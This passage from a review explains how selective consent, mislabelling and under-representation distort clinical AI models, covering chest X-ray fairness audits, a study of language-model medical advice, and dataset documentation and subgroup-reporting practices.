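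Wrong labels widened the gap far more. When the researchers changed a fifth of the women's positive X-ray labels to negative, the gap rose to 9 points, and when they changed all of them, it reached 48. In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out completely gave a smaller gap than including it. But in five of those six, the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so this is weak evidence for leaving anyone out.

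Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised under-representation. Their results and those of Alloula and colleagues support this for the number of records alone, at least in the groups and tasks they studied. But when Ceccon and colleagues removed only part of a group, the patients who remained were a random sample of it. Patients who consent or attend regularly are often not a random sample of their group, and this can cause errors even when the signs of disease are the same for everyone.

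### When the sick are less likely to take part

Data are missing not at random when the chance that they are missing depends on the outcome the model predicts, even among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose 20% of the 200 patients in group B have a disease, but only 10% of the sick patients consent, compared with 25% of the well ones.

| Group B | Sick | Well | Share who are sick |
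|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Patients in the data | 4 | 40 | 9.1% |

The data contain 44 patients from B, about as many as in the first example, so checking the group's share of the dataset would not reveal the problem. A model that learns B's disease rate from these records will predict less than half the true risk.

The size of the error follows from the odds, meaning the number of sick patients divided by the number of well ones:

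odds in the data = true odds × (consent rate of the sick / consent rate of the well)

Here the true odds are 40/160, or 0.25, and the ratio of consent rates is 0.4. The odds in the data are therefore 0.1, or one sick patient for every ten well ones. If consent depends only on whether a patient is sick, the odds for everyone in group B are scaled by the same 0.4. A patient whose true risk is 50% gets a prediction of 29%, and one whose true risk is 10% gets 4%. A clinic that followed up everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10% would miss the patients in B whose true risk was between 10% and about 22%.

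Recruiting more patients in the same way would not correct the error. Ten times as many would give 40 sick patients and 400 well ones, so 9.1% would still be sick. The larger sample would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. The C statistic within group B would not reveal the problem, because the ranking of patients stays the same.

In Auckland, women with metastatic cancer were less likely to have consented, so a model trained on the consenting patients would underestimate risk. In Geneva, people with cancer or heart failure were more likely to sign, so a model would overestimate it. Neither hospital's data are enough to estimate the size of the error in a real model, because other recorded characteristics, such as age, may account for part of the difference in consent.

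If consent in group A is unrelated to illness, a patient with a score of 9% has a 9% risk in A and a 20% risk in B. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures a score's unfairness by the size of such differences, because they make decisions based on the score less justified for one group than the other.

The harm to group B depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. Suppose that 20% of group A is also sick. The data then contain 96 sick patients from A and 4 from B, out of 524 in total. A model with no information about group membership would predict a risk of 19.1% for everyone, which is almost right for B. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, express the general point as

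p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

The prediction for a patient is an average of what the data imply for each group, weighted by how likely someone with the patient's characteristics is to belong to that group. If those characteristics identify the patient's group, the patient gets that group's prediction, with all its errors. Otherwise, data from the other groups dilute the errors in a small group's data.

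In 11 comparisons using medical images, Jones and Glocker relabelled a random quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. This lowered the group's recorded disease rate, much as selective consent does. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the group was hard to identify from the image, as with a patient's sex in photographs of the retina. Accuracy for the mislabelled group tended to fall further as the groups became easier to identify. Age, race and sex could be identified very reliably from chest X-rays, so leaving these details out of the record would not stop a model from using them.

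Hiding group membership from a model does not always solve the problem, because true disease rates often differ between groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves that when they differ, a model with no group information must make errors in at least one group. Whether it is better for a model to use this information depends on whether a difference in the data is real or a result of who took part, and it may be impossible to tell which from the data alone.

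### Why the usual test misses the fault

Developers usually test a model on held-back records from the same dataset, as the QR4 team did in England. This can show whether the model has memorised its training records, but not whether the dataset is skewed.

In the example of group B, about 9.1% of the held-back patients would be sick, as the model predicts, so the model would look perfectly calibrated despite being badly wrong about the group as a whole. Further analysis of these records could not expose the error, because a population for which the model is right could also have produced them. If 9.1% of group B were really sick, and 22% of sick and well patients alike consented, the data would again contain 4 sick patients and 40 well ones.

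Wrong labels can inflate a poor model's test results and lower a better model's. Suppose 100 patients in a group are sick, but doctors diagnosed only 60 of them. A model that reproduces the doctors' habits flags those 60 and scores 100% sensitivity against the recorded labels. A model that finds all 100 has the same sensitivity, but 40 of its correct answers count as false alarms. It therefore looks worse than the first model and may appear unfair when groups are compared.

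Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, questioned the conclusions of a well-known study of chest X-ray models. The researchers in that study found that the models wrongly reported no disease more often in underserved groups, and concluded that the models showed systematic underdiagnosis and might even amplify it. But they had split each dataset at random, so if doctors had underdiagnosed these groups, the test labels would contain the same mistakes as the training labels. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the test could not establish the cause, and that differences in age and disease rates between the groups could have produced similar results. They do not claim that the models were fair.

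Testing a model at a second hospital helps if that hospital's data is missing different patients, but if the same kinds of patients are missing, the test could produce the same result as at the first hospital. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals adopted, drew on data from three health systems, and critics later found that it performed poorly elsewhere. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) suggests that developers might have avoided these problems if they could have predicted how the model would perform in the wider population.

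Two recent methods try to estimate a model's performance in the wider population before anyone uses it there. Liu and colleagues calculate a worst case from the selected data, summary figures for the population, and full information on some of the factors that affect who is included, such as income. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates performance when a model moves to a new population after training on data in which only some patients' outcomes are known. In tests on intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the model's true performance than those of methods that corrected for only the change in population or only the missing outcomes.

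Both methods depend on assumptions that fail in the example of group B. Liu and colleagues assume that, once the factors behind selection are accounted for, whether a patient is in the dataset is unrelated to their health. Ulichney and Coston assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes are no sicker or healthier than the rest. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this from the observed data. To check it, researchers need outcomes for at least some of the missing patients, which the Auckland team obtained once the ethics committee dropped the consent requirement.

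## Measured differences in clinical AI performance between patient groups

Researchers often blame gaps in performance on under-representation. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), a systematic review, sorted the sources of bias reported in studies of diagnostic AI. The make-up of the data accounted for 38% of them, compared with 21% for algorithm design and 19% for faulty labels. These percentages measure how often researchers named a cause, not how much of any gap it produced.

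An audit of a finished model can measure a performance gap between patient groups but usually can't identify its cause. To test whether under-representation causes the gap, researchers have to change a group's share of the training data, hold everything else constant and measure the result. Most of the evidence from both audits and experiments comes from chest X-rays, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them for research.

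### Changing the mix of patients

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained a neural network to recognise 14 chest diseases. Their main dataset, from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contains 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. They set the share of women in the training images at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease. They ran the experiment 20 times with different random splits of the data. For each sex, they measured the AUC, which is equivalent to the C statistic for yes-or-no diagnoses. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means random guessing.

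Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Even when a quarter of the training images came from one sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with an equal split. The paper shows these drops in graphs without listing their sizes. Raising a sex's share from half to all of the images did not significantly improve results for that sex, so a balanced dataset worked about as well for each sex as a dataset of that sex alone. The team confirmed the pattern with two other types of network and with CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford Hospital.

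This is good evidence that having too few patients of one sex in a dataset can worsen a model's performance for that sex. However, the imbalances were more severe than those in the original datasets, where 43.5% of the NIH images and about 40% of the Stanford images came from women.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two datasets to test a rival explanation, that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed on women's X-rays. Breast tissue can mislead human radiologists too, according to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024). Weng and colleagues varied the share of women in the training data and compared the results across diseases. They concluded that the gaps between men and women came mainly from peculiarities of the datasets rather than from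 anatomy, and that the imbalance between the sexes in the training data was not the only cause.

Doctors treat a pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung, with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in both datasets, models were more likely to report no pneumothorax when a patient had no drain. A model that relies on drains works best for patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated. If one group in a dataset has fewer drains than another, the model could work worse for that group even if it is well represented in the data.

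More recent experiments use foundation models, which developers train on a very large collection of images and then adapt to a particular task with a smaller set. Alloula and colleagues adapted two such models for chest X-rays, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the smaller set by sex or race had little effect on average accuracy across groups, while balancing it by procedure type or X-ray angle raised accuracy by two to three percentage points. The researchers warn that people could use findings like theirs as an excuse not to invest in data on marginalised groups.

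A mixed dataset is not always best, at least when data are scarce. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) adapted a chest X-ray foundation model to detect enlarged hearts, using X-rays from patients under 60, patients aged 60 and over, or a mixture. Each training set had 5,000 X-rays of normal-sized hearts and between 100 and 500 of enlarged ones. The measure was average precision, which is high when the images that a model ranks as most likely to show disease do show it.

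| Training patients | Average precision with 100 enlarged hearts | Average precision with 500 enlarged hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 only | 0.596 | 0.670 |
| 60 and over only | 0.643 | 0.655 |
| Mixed ages | 0.538 | 0.654 |

With 100 enlarged hearts in the training data, both single-age sets performed significantly better than the mixture. With 300, the mixture outperformed the younger set by 0.030, and with 500 it did not differ significantly from either. The team also adapted a model to detect diabetic eye disease, using a dataset of 4,147 retinal photographs. In that test, the mixture outperformed the older set by 0.054 with 300 diseased eyes in the training data, but was neither significantly better nor significantly worse with 100 or 400.

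These scores combine test patients of all ages, and enlarged hearts were about seven times as common among the older ones. The scores therefore do not show how well a model worked for the age group left out of its training. The researchers also did not measure how much retraining the models would change the results. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that mixing in more groups helps at every dataset size.

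In all these experiments, researchers chose how many members of a group to include, but did not make sick members less likely to be included than healthy ones. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) comes closer to what happens when illness affects who takes part. The researchers trained models to detect disease from photoacoustic images, which are made using laser light and ultrasound. They built training sets in which disease was equally common in both sexes, twice as common in men, five times as common in men, or present only in men. The models learned to use a patient's sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis. With only 40 test cases, the study can illustrate this mechanism but can't reliably estimate how large the effect is.

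### Who gets a false all-clear?

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, carried out the audit that drew most attention to gaps in medical imaging. They trained networks on the NIH and Stanford datasets, on a third from a Boston hospital, and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. Their main concern was a false all-clear. If a hospital used such a model to decide which patients to see first, people with a false all-clear would have to wait. For each group, the researchers calculated

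underdiagnosis rate = P(model reports no finding | group, X-ray has a finding)

Here a finding is any disease or abnormality that the dataset's labels cover. The threshold, the score at which the model reports that an X-ray is clear, was the same for every group.

Only the Boston data included race and insurance. Underdiagnosis in that data was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, were underdiagnosed more often than white women. In the NIH data, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80, although the figure for the over-80s came from only 37 images.

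Group size does not explain this pattern well. The groups with higher rates included women (48% of the Boston images) and Black patients (19%), but not Asian patients (3%).

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) used the same Boston collection to audit a model that links images with text. The model's underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

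Bernhardt and colleagues criticised the 2021 audit for testing models on labels that could contain the same mistakes as the training labels. They also argued that a single threshold will produce unequal error rates whenever groups differ in age or in how common disease is. In the Stanford data, 7% of white women over 40 had an X-ray with no finding, compared with 21% of Black women under 40. A model that has learned this difference will tend to clear younger women more readily, including some who are ill.

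In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers should rule out other differences between patients before attributing a performance gap to the patients' group.

The difference in disease rates also means that no single measure settles which group the model treats worse. Suppose that in every group a model wrongly clears 10% of X-rays with a finding and correctly clears 60% of those without one. If π is the share of a group's X-rays that have no finding, then

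share of cleared X-rays that have a finding = 0.1(1 − π) / [0.1(1 − π) + 0.6π]

For white women over 40, with π = 7%, this comes to 69%. For Black women under 40, with π = 21%, it is 39%. The underdiagnosis rate is the same for both groups, but an all-clear is much less reliable for the older women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar pattern when they calculated how often a cleared patient was really ill: the gaps tended to favour women over men and younger patients over older ones, the opposite of the underdiagnosis gaps.

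Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in the magazine *The Pathologist*, that the team accepted several of the criticisms in their reply. They agreed that differences in disease rates matter and that biased data make training difficult. They also acknowledged problems with the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. (Bernhardt and colleagues note that for "no finding", the software's agreement with radiologists was as low as 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect.) But the team maintained that the datasets contain biases and that developers must deal with them before hospitals use such models.

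Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already conceded in the original paper that separate thresholds for each group could easily equalise underdiagnosis rates. However, this could create large differences in false alarms, and the hospital would need to know each patient's group. For small combined groups, such as young Hispanic women on Medicaid, there may be too few patients to set a threshold reliably. The exchange left little doubt that the error rates differed, but it did not establish why.

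### Poor ranking or the wrong threshold?

If a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group lower scores overall, a shared threshold will produce fewer false alarms and more missed cases in that group. Changing the threshold for that group can correct this, but it cannot make up for less accurate ranking within the group.

To find out which problem was more common, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models. They built these from nine publicly available encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output for each of 13 findings. They set every model's threshold to catch 80% of the positive images in a validation set, and compared Black, white, Asian and Hispanic patients. (The Stanford data had no Hispanic test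 patients.)

| Differences by race | Boston hospital | Stanford Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median gap in AUC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| AUC gap typically needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant gap in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false alarms, per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

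False alarms therefore differed clearly by race, but how well the models ranked patients did not differ significantly. That does not prove the ranking was equally good for every race. In Boston, the median gap in AUC was larger than the 0.046 expected by chance, and the test could have missed a true gap of several points. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for larger studies designed to test whether the groups' AUCs are equal.

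A group with fewer false alarms could also have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the median model raised false alarms on 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays without the finding and 28% of white patients'. But it detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in white patients. This is consistent with a shared threshold set too high for one group, although differences by race in the share of findings detected were not statistically significant in either hospital as a whole.

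A difference between hospitals could also appear to be a difference between races, because the hospitals had different proportions of each race. When the researchers pooled the patients from all their chest X-ray datasets, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUC, but none had one within either hospital.

Many datasets also include several images of the same patient, and treating these as independent makes chance differences look meaningful. When the team shuffled patients' races at random, tests that counted images found a significant gap in false alarms 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% for tests that counted patients. Some published gaps may therefore be less certain than they seem, but 16 of the 21 gaps in chest X-ray studies that Lotfinia and colleagues re-examined remained significant after an adjustment for repeated images.

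Balancing the encoders' training data by race did not remove the gap in false alarms. The team trained some encoders on the natural mix of Boston patients and others on 5,576 images from each of five racial categories. The median gap within hospitals was 8.9 per 100 with the natural mix and 9.6 with the balanced one. Even an untrained encoder with random settings gave a gap of 9.3. The researchers still trained the final classifiers on the datasets' natural mix, so the gap may have arisen at that stage, and balancing the classifiers' data might have had a different effect.

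Such a gap could also come from selective consent, as in the example of group B, or from real differences in disease rates.

### Age, insurance and sex

Age had a stronger effect on performance than race. Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of different ages within the same hospital and found significant gaps in AUC in 64 of the 117 models and in false alarm rates in 116. Adjusting thresholds would often not be enough to correct the age differences, because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

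*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a model that performed best for patients aged 40 to 64 in three datasets, with AUCs of 0.883, 0.938 and 0.966. It performed worse for younger and older patients, who were also under-represented in its training data. The paper takes this pattern as a sign that the model inherited its bias from the data. However, the researchers did not vary the mix of ages in the training data, so they cannot rule out that X-rays of very young and very old patients were harder to read.

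Medicaid coverage is a rough indicator of poverty. Lotfinia and colleagues initially found significant gaps in AUC between insurance groups in 59 models. But people aged 60 and over accounted for 81% of the X-rays from patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, compared with 28% for Medicaid. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, no gap in AUC was significant, and only 18 models had a significant gap in false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had left Medicare out of their comparison because of this age difference. The evidence that chest X-ray models perform worse for poorer patients is therefore weaker than the evidence for differences by age.

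Differences in performance between men and women varied with the disease and the dataset, and some models worked better for women. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant gaps in AUC in only one of five chest X-ray datasets. In that dataset, from Spain, seven of the nine models for detecting enlarged hearts worked better for women. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023) reports the same direction of difference in brain scans.

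*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used 22,281 Stanford images to test another model for detecting enlarged hearts. The model's overall AUC was 0.85, and its performance differed only slightly between the recorded groups. The researchers then looked for groups that the records did not name, since a model can perform equally well for men and women overall and still perform poorly for a smaller group within either.

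*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) cites research by Movva and colleagues (2023), who compared broad racial categories with more detailed ones and found that the broad ones may understate racial disparities.

### Skin, eyes, breasts and behaviour

Results from studies of skin images are mixed. Ceccon and colleagues found a gap in sensitivity between light and dark skin. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight models that distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions, using 2,394 images of the two lightest skin types and 689 of the two darkest, and found no significant difference by skin type in AUC, sensitivity or false alarms. However, a gap in AUC typically had to reach 0.074 to be significant, so the models could still have been moderately worse for dark skin.

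Human dermatologists may show a pattern similar to that of the chest X-ray models. In one published study that Lotfinia and colleagues re-examined, the dermatologists' error rates differed significantly between patient groups in all four comparisons, but neither of the two gaps in AUC was significant.

Eight models for glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, also showed no significant gaps by race, ethnicity or sex. But only 104 of the 3,000 test patients were Hispanic, so the gap in AUC between Hispanic and other patients would have had to reach about 0.097 to be significant. Differences by age were again large. The median gap between the age groups with the most and the fewest false alarms was 42 per 100 healthy images for glaucoma and 32 for skin lesions.

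*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) shows how wrong labels can worsen a model's performance for a well-represented group. The researchers trained models to classify breast density from mammograms and deliberately mislabelled images from one group. They defined the groups by the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, which a model can recognise from the image. In one experiment, where the mislabelled group was the majority, the model's sensitivity in that group fell from 89.8% to 51.8% when the researchers chose its threshold using the wrong labels instead of the correct ones.

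Correcting the labels on the images used to set the threshold largely solved this problem, but adding more images with the same faulty labels would not have. Because the groups were machines rather than ethnic groups, the result demonstrates a mechanism and does not measure how well breast-screening AI works for women of different backgrounds.

Not every clinical model shows a performance gap between patient groups. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* cites a study by Yagi and colleagues (2022) in which models that read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, performed well across groups. Their performance varied more with patients' heart abnormalities.

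The direction of an error can also change when software replaces an older method. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (2026) describes an algorithm that combines several sources of information about a child. It worked well for most children but systematically underdiagnosed those from marginalised groups, whom the original diagnostic measures had systematically overdiagnosed. The researchers think the algorithm failed some fairness tests because autism was very common in their sample. Results might differ in a clinic where autism is less common.

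### When patients write to a language model

Some newer decision-support tools can advise patients directly, using large language models, which generate text in answer to a question. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a patient writes affects this advice. They used 61 computer-generated cancer cases, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from the online forum Reddit, excluding cases in which the patient's sex was medically relevant. They changed the wording or formatting in nine ways without altering the medical facts.

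Four models (GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med) answered each version three times. The researchers recorded whether the models advised managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other medical resource. They compared the changes in advice with those that occurred when a model answered the original message again, because language models can answer the same question differently. The table shows the increase over that baseline, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home.

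| Change to the message | Patients it was meant to imitate | Changed advice | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain language | People anxious about their health | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic language | People who express themselves dramatically | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Typing errors | People with limited English or little skill with technology | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | People with limited English or little skill with technology | 6.4 | 3.1 |
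| Gender swapped | Women, or men where the original patient was a woman | 7.8 | 5.1 |

Uncertain wording changed the advice more than most of the other edits, but it was not especially likely to result in too little care. Of the nine changes, only typing errors caused a smaller increase in patients wrongly told to manage at home. Uncertain wording also raised the share of patients who should have seen a clinician but were not advised to, by about two percentage points. The study is better evidence that these models were unstable in general than that they treated patients who sounded uncertain particularly badly. Gourabathina and colleagues caution that a given change in wording will not reliably push the advice in one direction.

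Overall accuracy did not change when the researchers changed the messages, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not have noticed that the models were wrongly recommending less care more often. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

In a further test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, in formats that included a simulated conversation with a patient. Seven of the changes each reduced accuracy, by about seven points on average. The researchers left out uncertain and dramatic language because clinicians had written the cases and the wording did not reflect how a patient would write. The test therefore did not measure accuracy in conversations with uncertain patients, although many people would use such a system through conversation.

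The edits also only approximated how patients write. A small language model produced the uncertain and dramatic versions and classified the advice in the answers, although the researchers checked samples by hand. Adding typing errors to an English message does not show how someone writes when they lack the words to describe a symptom. The four models are also several generations old, so the figures may not apply to the models patients use now. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) examines how the framing of a patient's question affects language models' medical answers.

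These results do not show that anxious patients or people with limited English were missing from the training data, because Gourabathina and colleagues did not vary that data. In an MIT News article, Gourabathina gives another possible reason for the results. Developers often train and test these models on exam questions, then use them for very different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is. A model could be trained on many messages from worried patients and still fail to distinguish their worry from their symptoms.

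### The patients these studies can compare

The audits compare patients by the characteristics that datasets record, mainly sex and age, and sometimes race or insurance. None of the studies above compares patients who agreed to research with those who refused or never replied, or native speakers with people who needed an interpreter. The language-model study comes closest to the second comparison, but it simulated these patients using a system and did not examine whether they were absent from the system's training data.

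Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain that, in the Boston collection, the hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care. About 100,000 X-rays from people who came only to the emergency department lack this information, so any comparison by race leaves out many of the patients most likely to use the emergency department instead of a regular doctor.

The NIH images are limited in a different way because they come from a hospital that admits only people with an illness its researchers are studying, and treats them without charge. Its patients had to hear about a study, qualify for it and come to the hospital, so they may differ from people who seldom see a doctor. Larrazabal and colleagues could balance men and women within this collection, but they could not add types of patient it did not include.

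Age is the closest link between these results and the losses at the consent stage. People aged 80 and over were especially likely to be missing from consent-based data in Auckland, Nijmegen and the German practice, and imaging models show some of their largest performance gaps between age groups. But most of these models were trained on archives of de-identified hospital images, so refusals are unlikely to have caused the gaps. Training a model only on images from consenting patients would leave even fewer very old people in its data.

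## Detecting missing groups and the legal duty to look for them

A dataset does not record who is missing from it, so a hospital needs outside information on who its patients are, which of them it asked for permission and what they answered. It can use this information to check the data before anyone trains a model. Checks on the finished model then show whether the gaps matter.

### Comparing the data with the patients

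The right comparison depends on where the hospital will use the system. A model that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate has to suit the hospital's inpatients. A screening tool for a whole town has to suit its residents, including people who never see a doctor and are therefore missing from the hospital's own patient list too. For each group, the hospital can calculate

representation ratio = group's share of the data / group's share of the people to be served

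A ratio of 1 means the group is proportionately represented. In the earlier example of a hospital with two groups, group B's ratio was 0.38. The groups have to be fairly narrow, as the shortage of very old patients in the German practice showed.

The ratio does not explain the shortage. Where data need consent, the share of a group that ends up in the dataset is

share included = share asked × share of those asked who can decide × share of those who then agree

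Two groups can have the same ratio for quite different reasons, as in this invented example.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for consent | 90% | 50% |
| Able to decide, among those asked | 95% | 70% |
| Agreed, among those able to decide | 35% | 86% |
| In the data | 30% | 30% |

Most people in group C refuse consent, and half of group D never get the chance to give it. A hospital that kept only the signed forms could not tell the two groups apart, and might spend money reassuring people who needed an interpreter. Counting refusals separately from people who never got the chance would show the difference. The nurses in the German emergency departments kept a count of this kind. It requires only totals for each group, so a hospital can keep it without studying the medical records of anyone who refused.

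Counting a group's members in a dataset will not show whether too few of them are sick, as in the example of selective consent. Comparing the group's disease rate in the dataset with the rate from a registry, or from an anonymous count of all the hospital's patients, would reveal the shortage.

### Checking the finished model

Developers then measure the model's performance in each group and give a margin of error, which for a small group can be very wide. An overall figure on its own leaves almost anything possible. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate the lowest sensitivity that a group could have:

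lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Here S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the test patients (strictly, of those with the disease). Lunit Insight CXR, which reads chest X-rays, had an average sensitivity of 84% across the published studies, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. Its sensitivity for women could therefore have been as low as 66%. For a group that made up 14% of the patients, which was typical for Asian patients, it could have been zero. These are mathematical limits and don't measure the real gaps.

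Measuring a system's accuracy in each group takes many patients. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points requires roughly 139 people with the disease in each group, or about 1,400 people per group if one in ten of those tested has the disease. A group that made up 2% of patients would reach 1,400 only in a test of 70,000 people, unless the researchers deliberately recruited its members. Walston and colleagues calculate that 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software were probably too small to compare even men and women.

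Testing a model on outside data can expose faults shared by its training data and a test set drawn from the same source. In an interview for *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2025), a medical product consultant said several developers had reported that a model trained on half of a large dataset did well on the other half but gave different results on data from elsewhere. For a model trained on volunteers, de-identified hospital records used without consent are a better test than data from a second group of volunteers, which may lack the same kinds of patients as the first.

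Unlike all of these checks, monitoring the system in use can include people who refused to share their data or never answered the letter, because a hospital normally runs its software on every patient. Whether the hospital may analyse their results depends on local rules about consent and quality checks. The hospital also needs to learn what happened to the patients whom the system did not flag. If a missed illness comes to light only at a later visit, monitoring will understate the errors among people who seldom come back.

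### What dataset makers should disclose

Most developers use data that somebody else collected, and can only guess who is missing unless the collector tells them. The international project STANDING Together tried to settle what collectors should disclose. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations, 18 for people who make datasets and 11 for those who use them. The project developed these through repeated rounds of voting and comment, with 194 participants from 25 countries in the first round and 71 in the third. A meeting of 26 people then settled the wording.

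Two of the recommendations for dataset makers relate to consent. One is to describe where the data came from, what patients were told about its use and whether they consented. If nobody informed or asked the patients, or if nobody knows, dataset makers should state this in the documentation. The other is to name any groups known to be missing and explain why. Alderman and colleagues give the example of people with impaired mobility, who may be under-represented in a trial's data because they cannot attend an appointment to check whether they qualify.

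Dataset makers should also report how many patients have "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" in fields such as ethnicity, and whether patients supplied these details themselves. They should explain gaps in the records, especially when the gaps are more common in some groups than in others.

For the university hospital in Nijmegen, such a description would include the low consent rate among Syrian-born patients and the lack of information in their language. A developer could then see that the data were a poor basis for a triage tool in a district with many refugees. The recommendation on missing groups does not require a count of refusals, so a dataset maker could also comply by writing a much vaguer sentence.

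Developers who use the data should investigate how their own choices could introduce bias, record those choices and test the effect on different groups. Alderman and colleagues particularly emphasize groups that already have worse health. These groups vary with the purpose of the system, so developers have to identify them for each product instead of using a standard list of sexes and races.

The recommendations are voluntary, although funders and regulators may choose to make them compulsory. They rest on agreement among experts, not on evidence that well-documented datasets lead to fairer models. Their most useful effect may be to change how buyers interpret a lack of disclosure. Alderman and colleagues want people to treat missing information about a dataset's limits as a limitation in itself, so that a maker who discloses a 35% loss does not look worse than one who discloses nothing.

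### What developers report

Published tests of commercial products fall well short of this. Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies of 252 radiology products and recorded whether each study reported patient numbers and product results by sex, age or race.

| Characteristic | Studies with patient numbers by group | Studies with results by group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 |
| Age | 79 | 67 |
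| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 |
| Any of the three | 392 | 83 |

Six of the 83 studies that reported results by group did not give the number of patients in those groups, which leaves 77 studies (14%) that reported both. The comparison by sex did not apply to 92 studies, such as those of breast or prostate scans. More than half of the products had only one published study of any kind.

Reporting of results by group did not clearly improve over time. Each later year of publication multiplied the odds of such reporting by 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.13), so the data are compatible with a slow improvement or none. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were no better or worse at this than others. One author designed and carried out the review, which could have affected which studies it included. Manufacturers may also have unpublished results, since regulators do not require them to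 publish the evidence they submit. Even so, a doctor can rarely find out from the literature whether a product works for Asian patients.

Demographic reporting is also incomplete in ophthalmology. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 58.6% of studies published from 2020 to 2023 reported patients' sex or gender and 35.8% reported their race, ethnicity or ancestry. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved in Japan whose official information gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three of the products did give results by make of scanner, so companies can evidently break down their results when they consider a difference relevant. For one of the three, which detects lung nodules, sensitivity ranged from 65% on one manufacturer's machines to 69% on another's.

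Language and income receive even less attention. *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)* found that the tools it reviewed were weakest in reporting by group. SenseToKnow was the only tool with explicit evidence of stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity, but it had none for family income or language.

Walston and colleagues point out that regulatory approval in the United States or Europe shows that a product performs adequately for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. Three devices had evidence on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission.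 The studies often excluded vulnerable patients, so the same people can be missing from both the training data and the trial that might have revealed the consequences.

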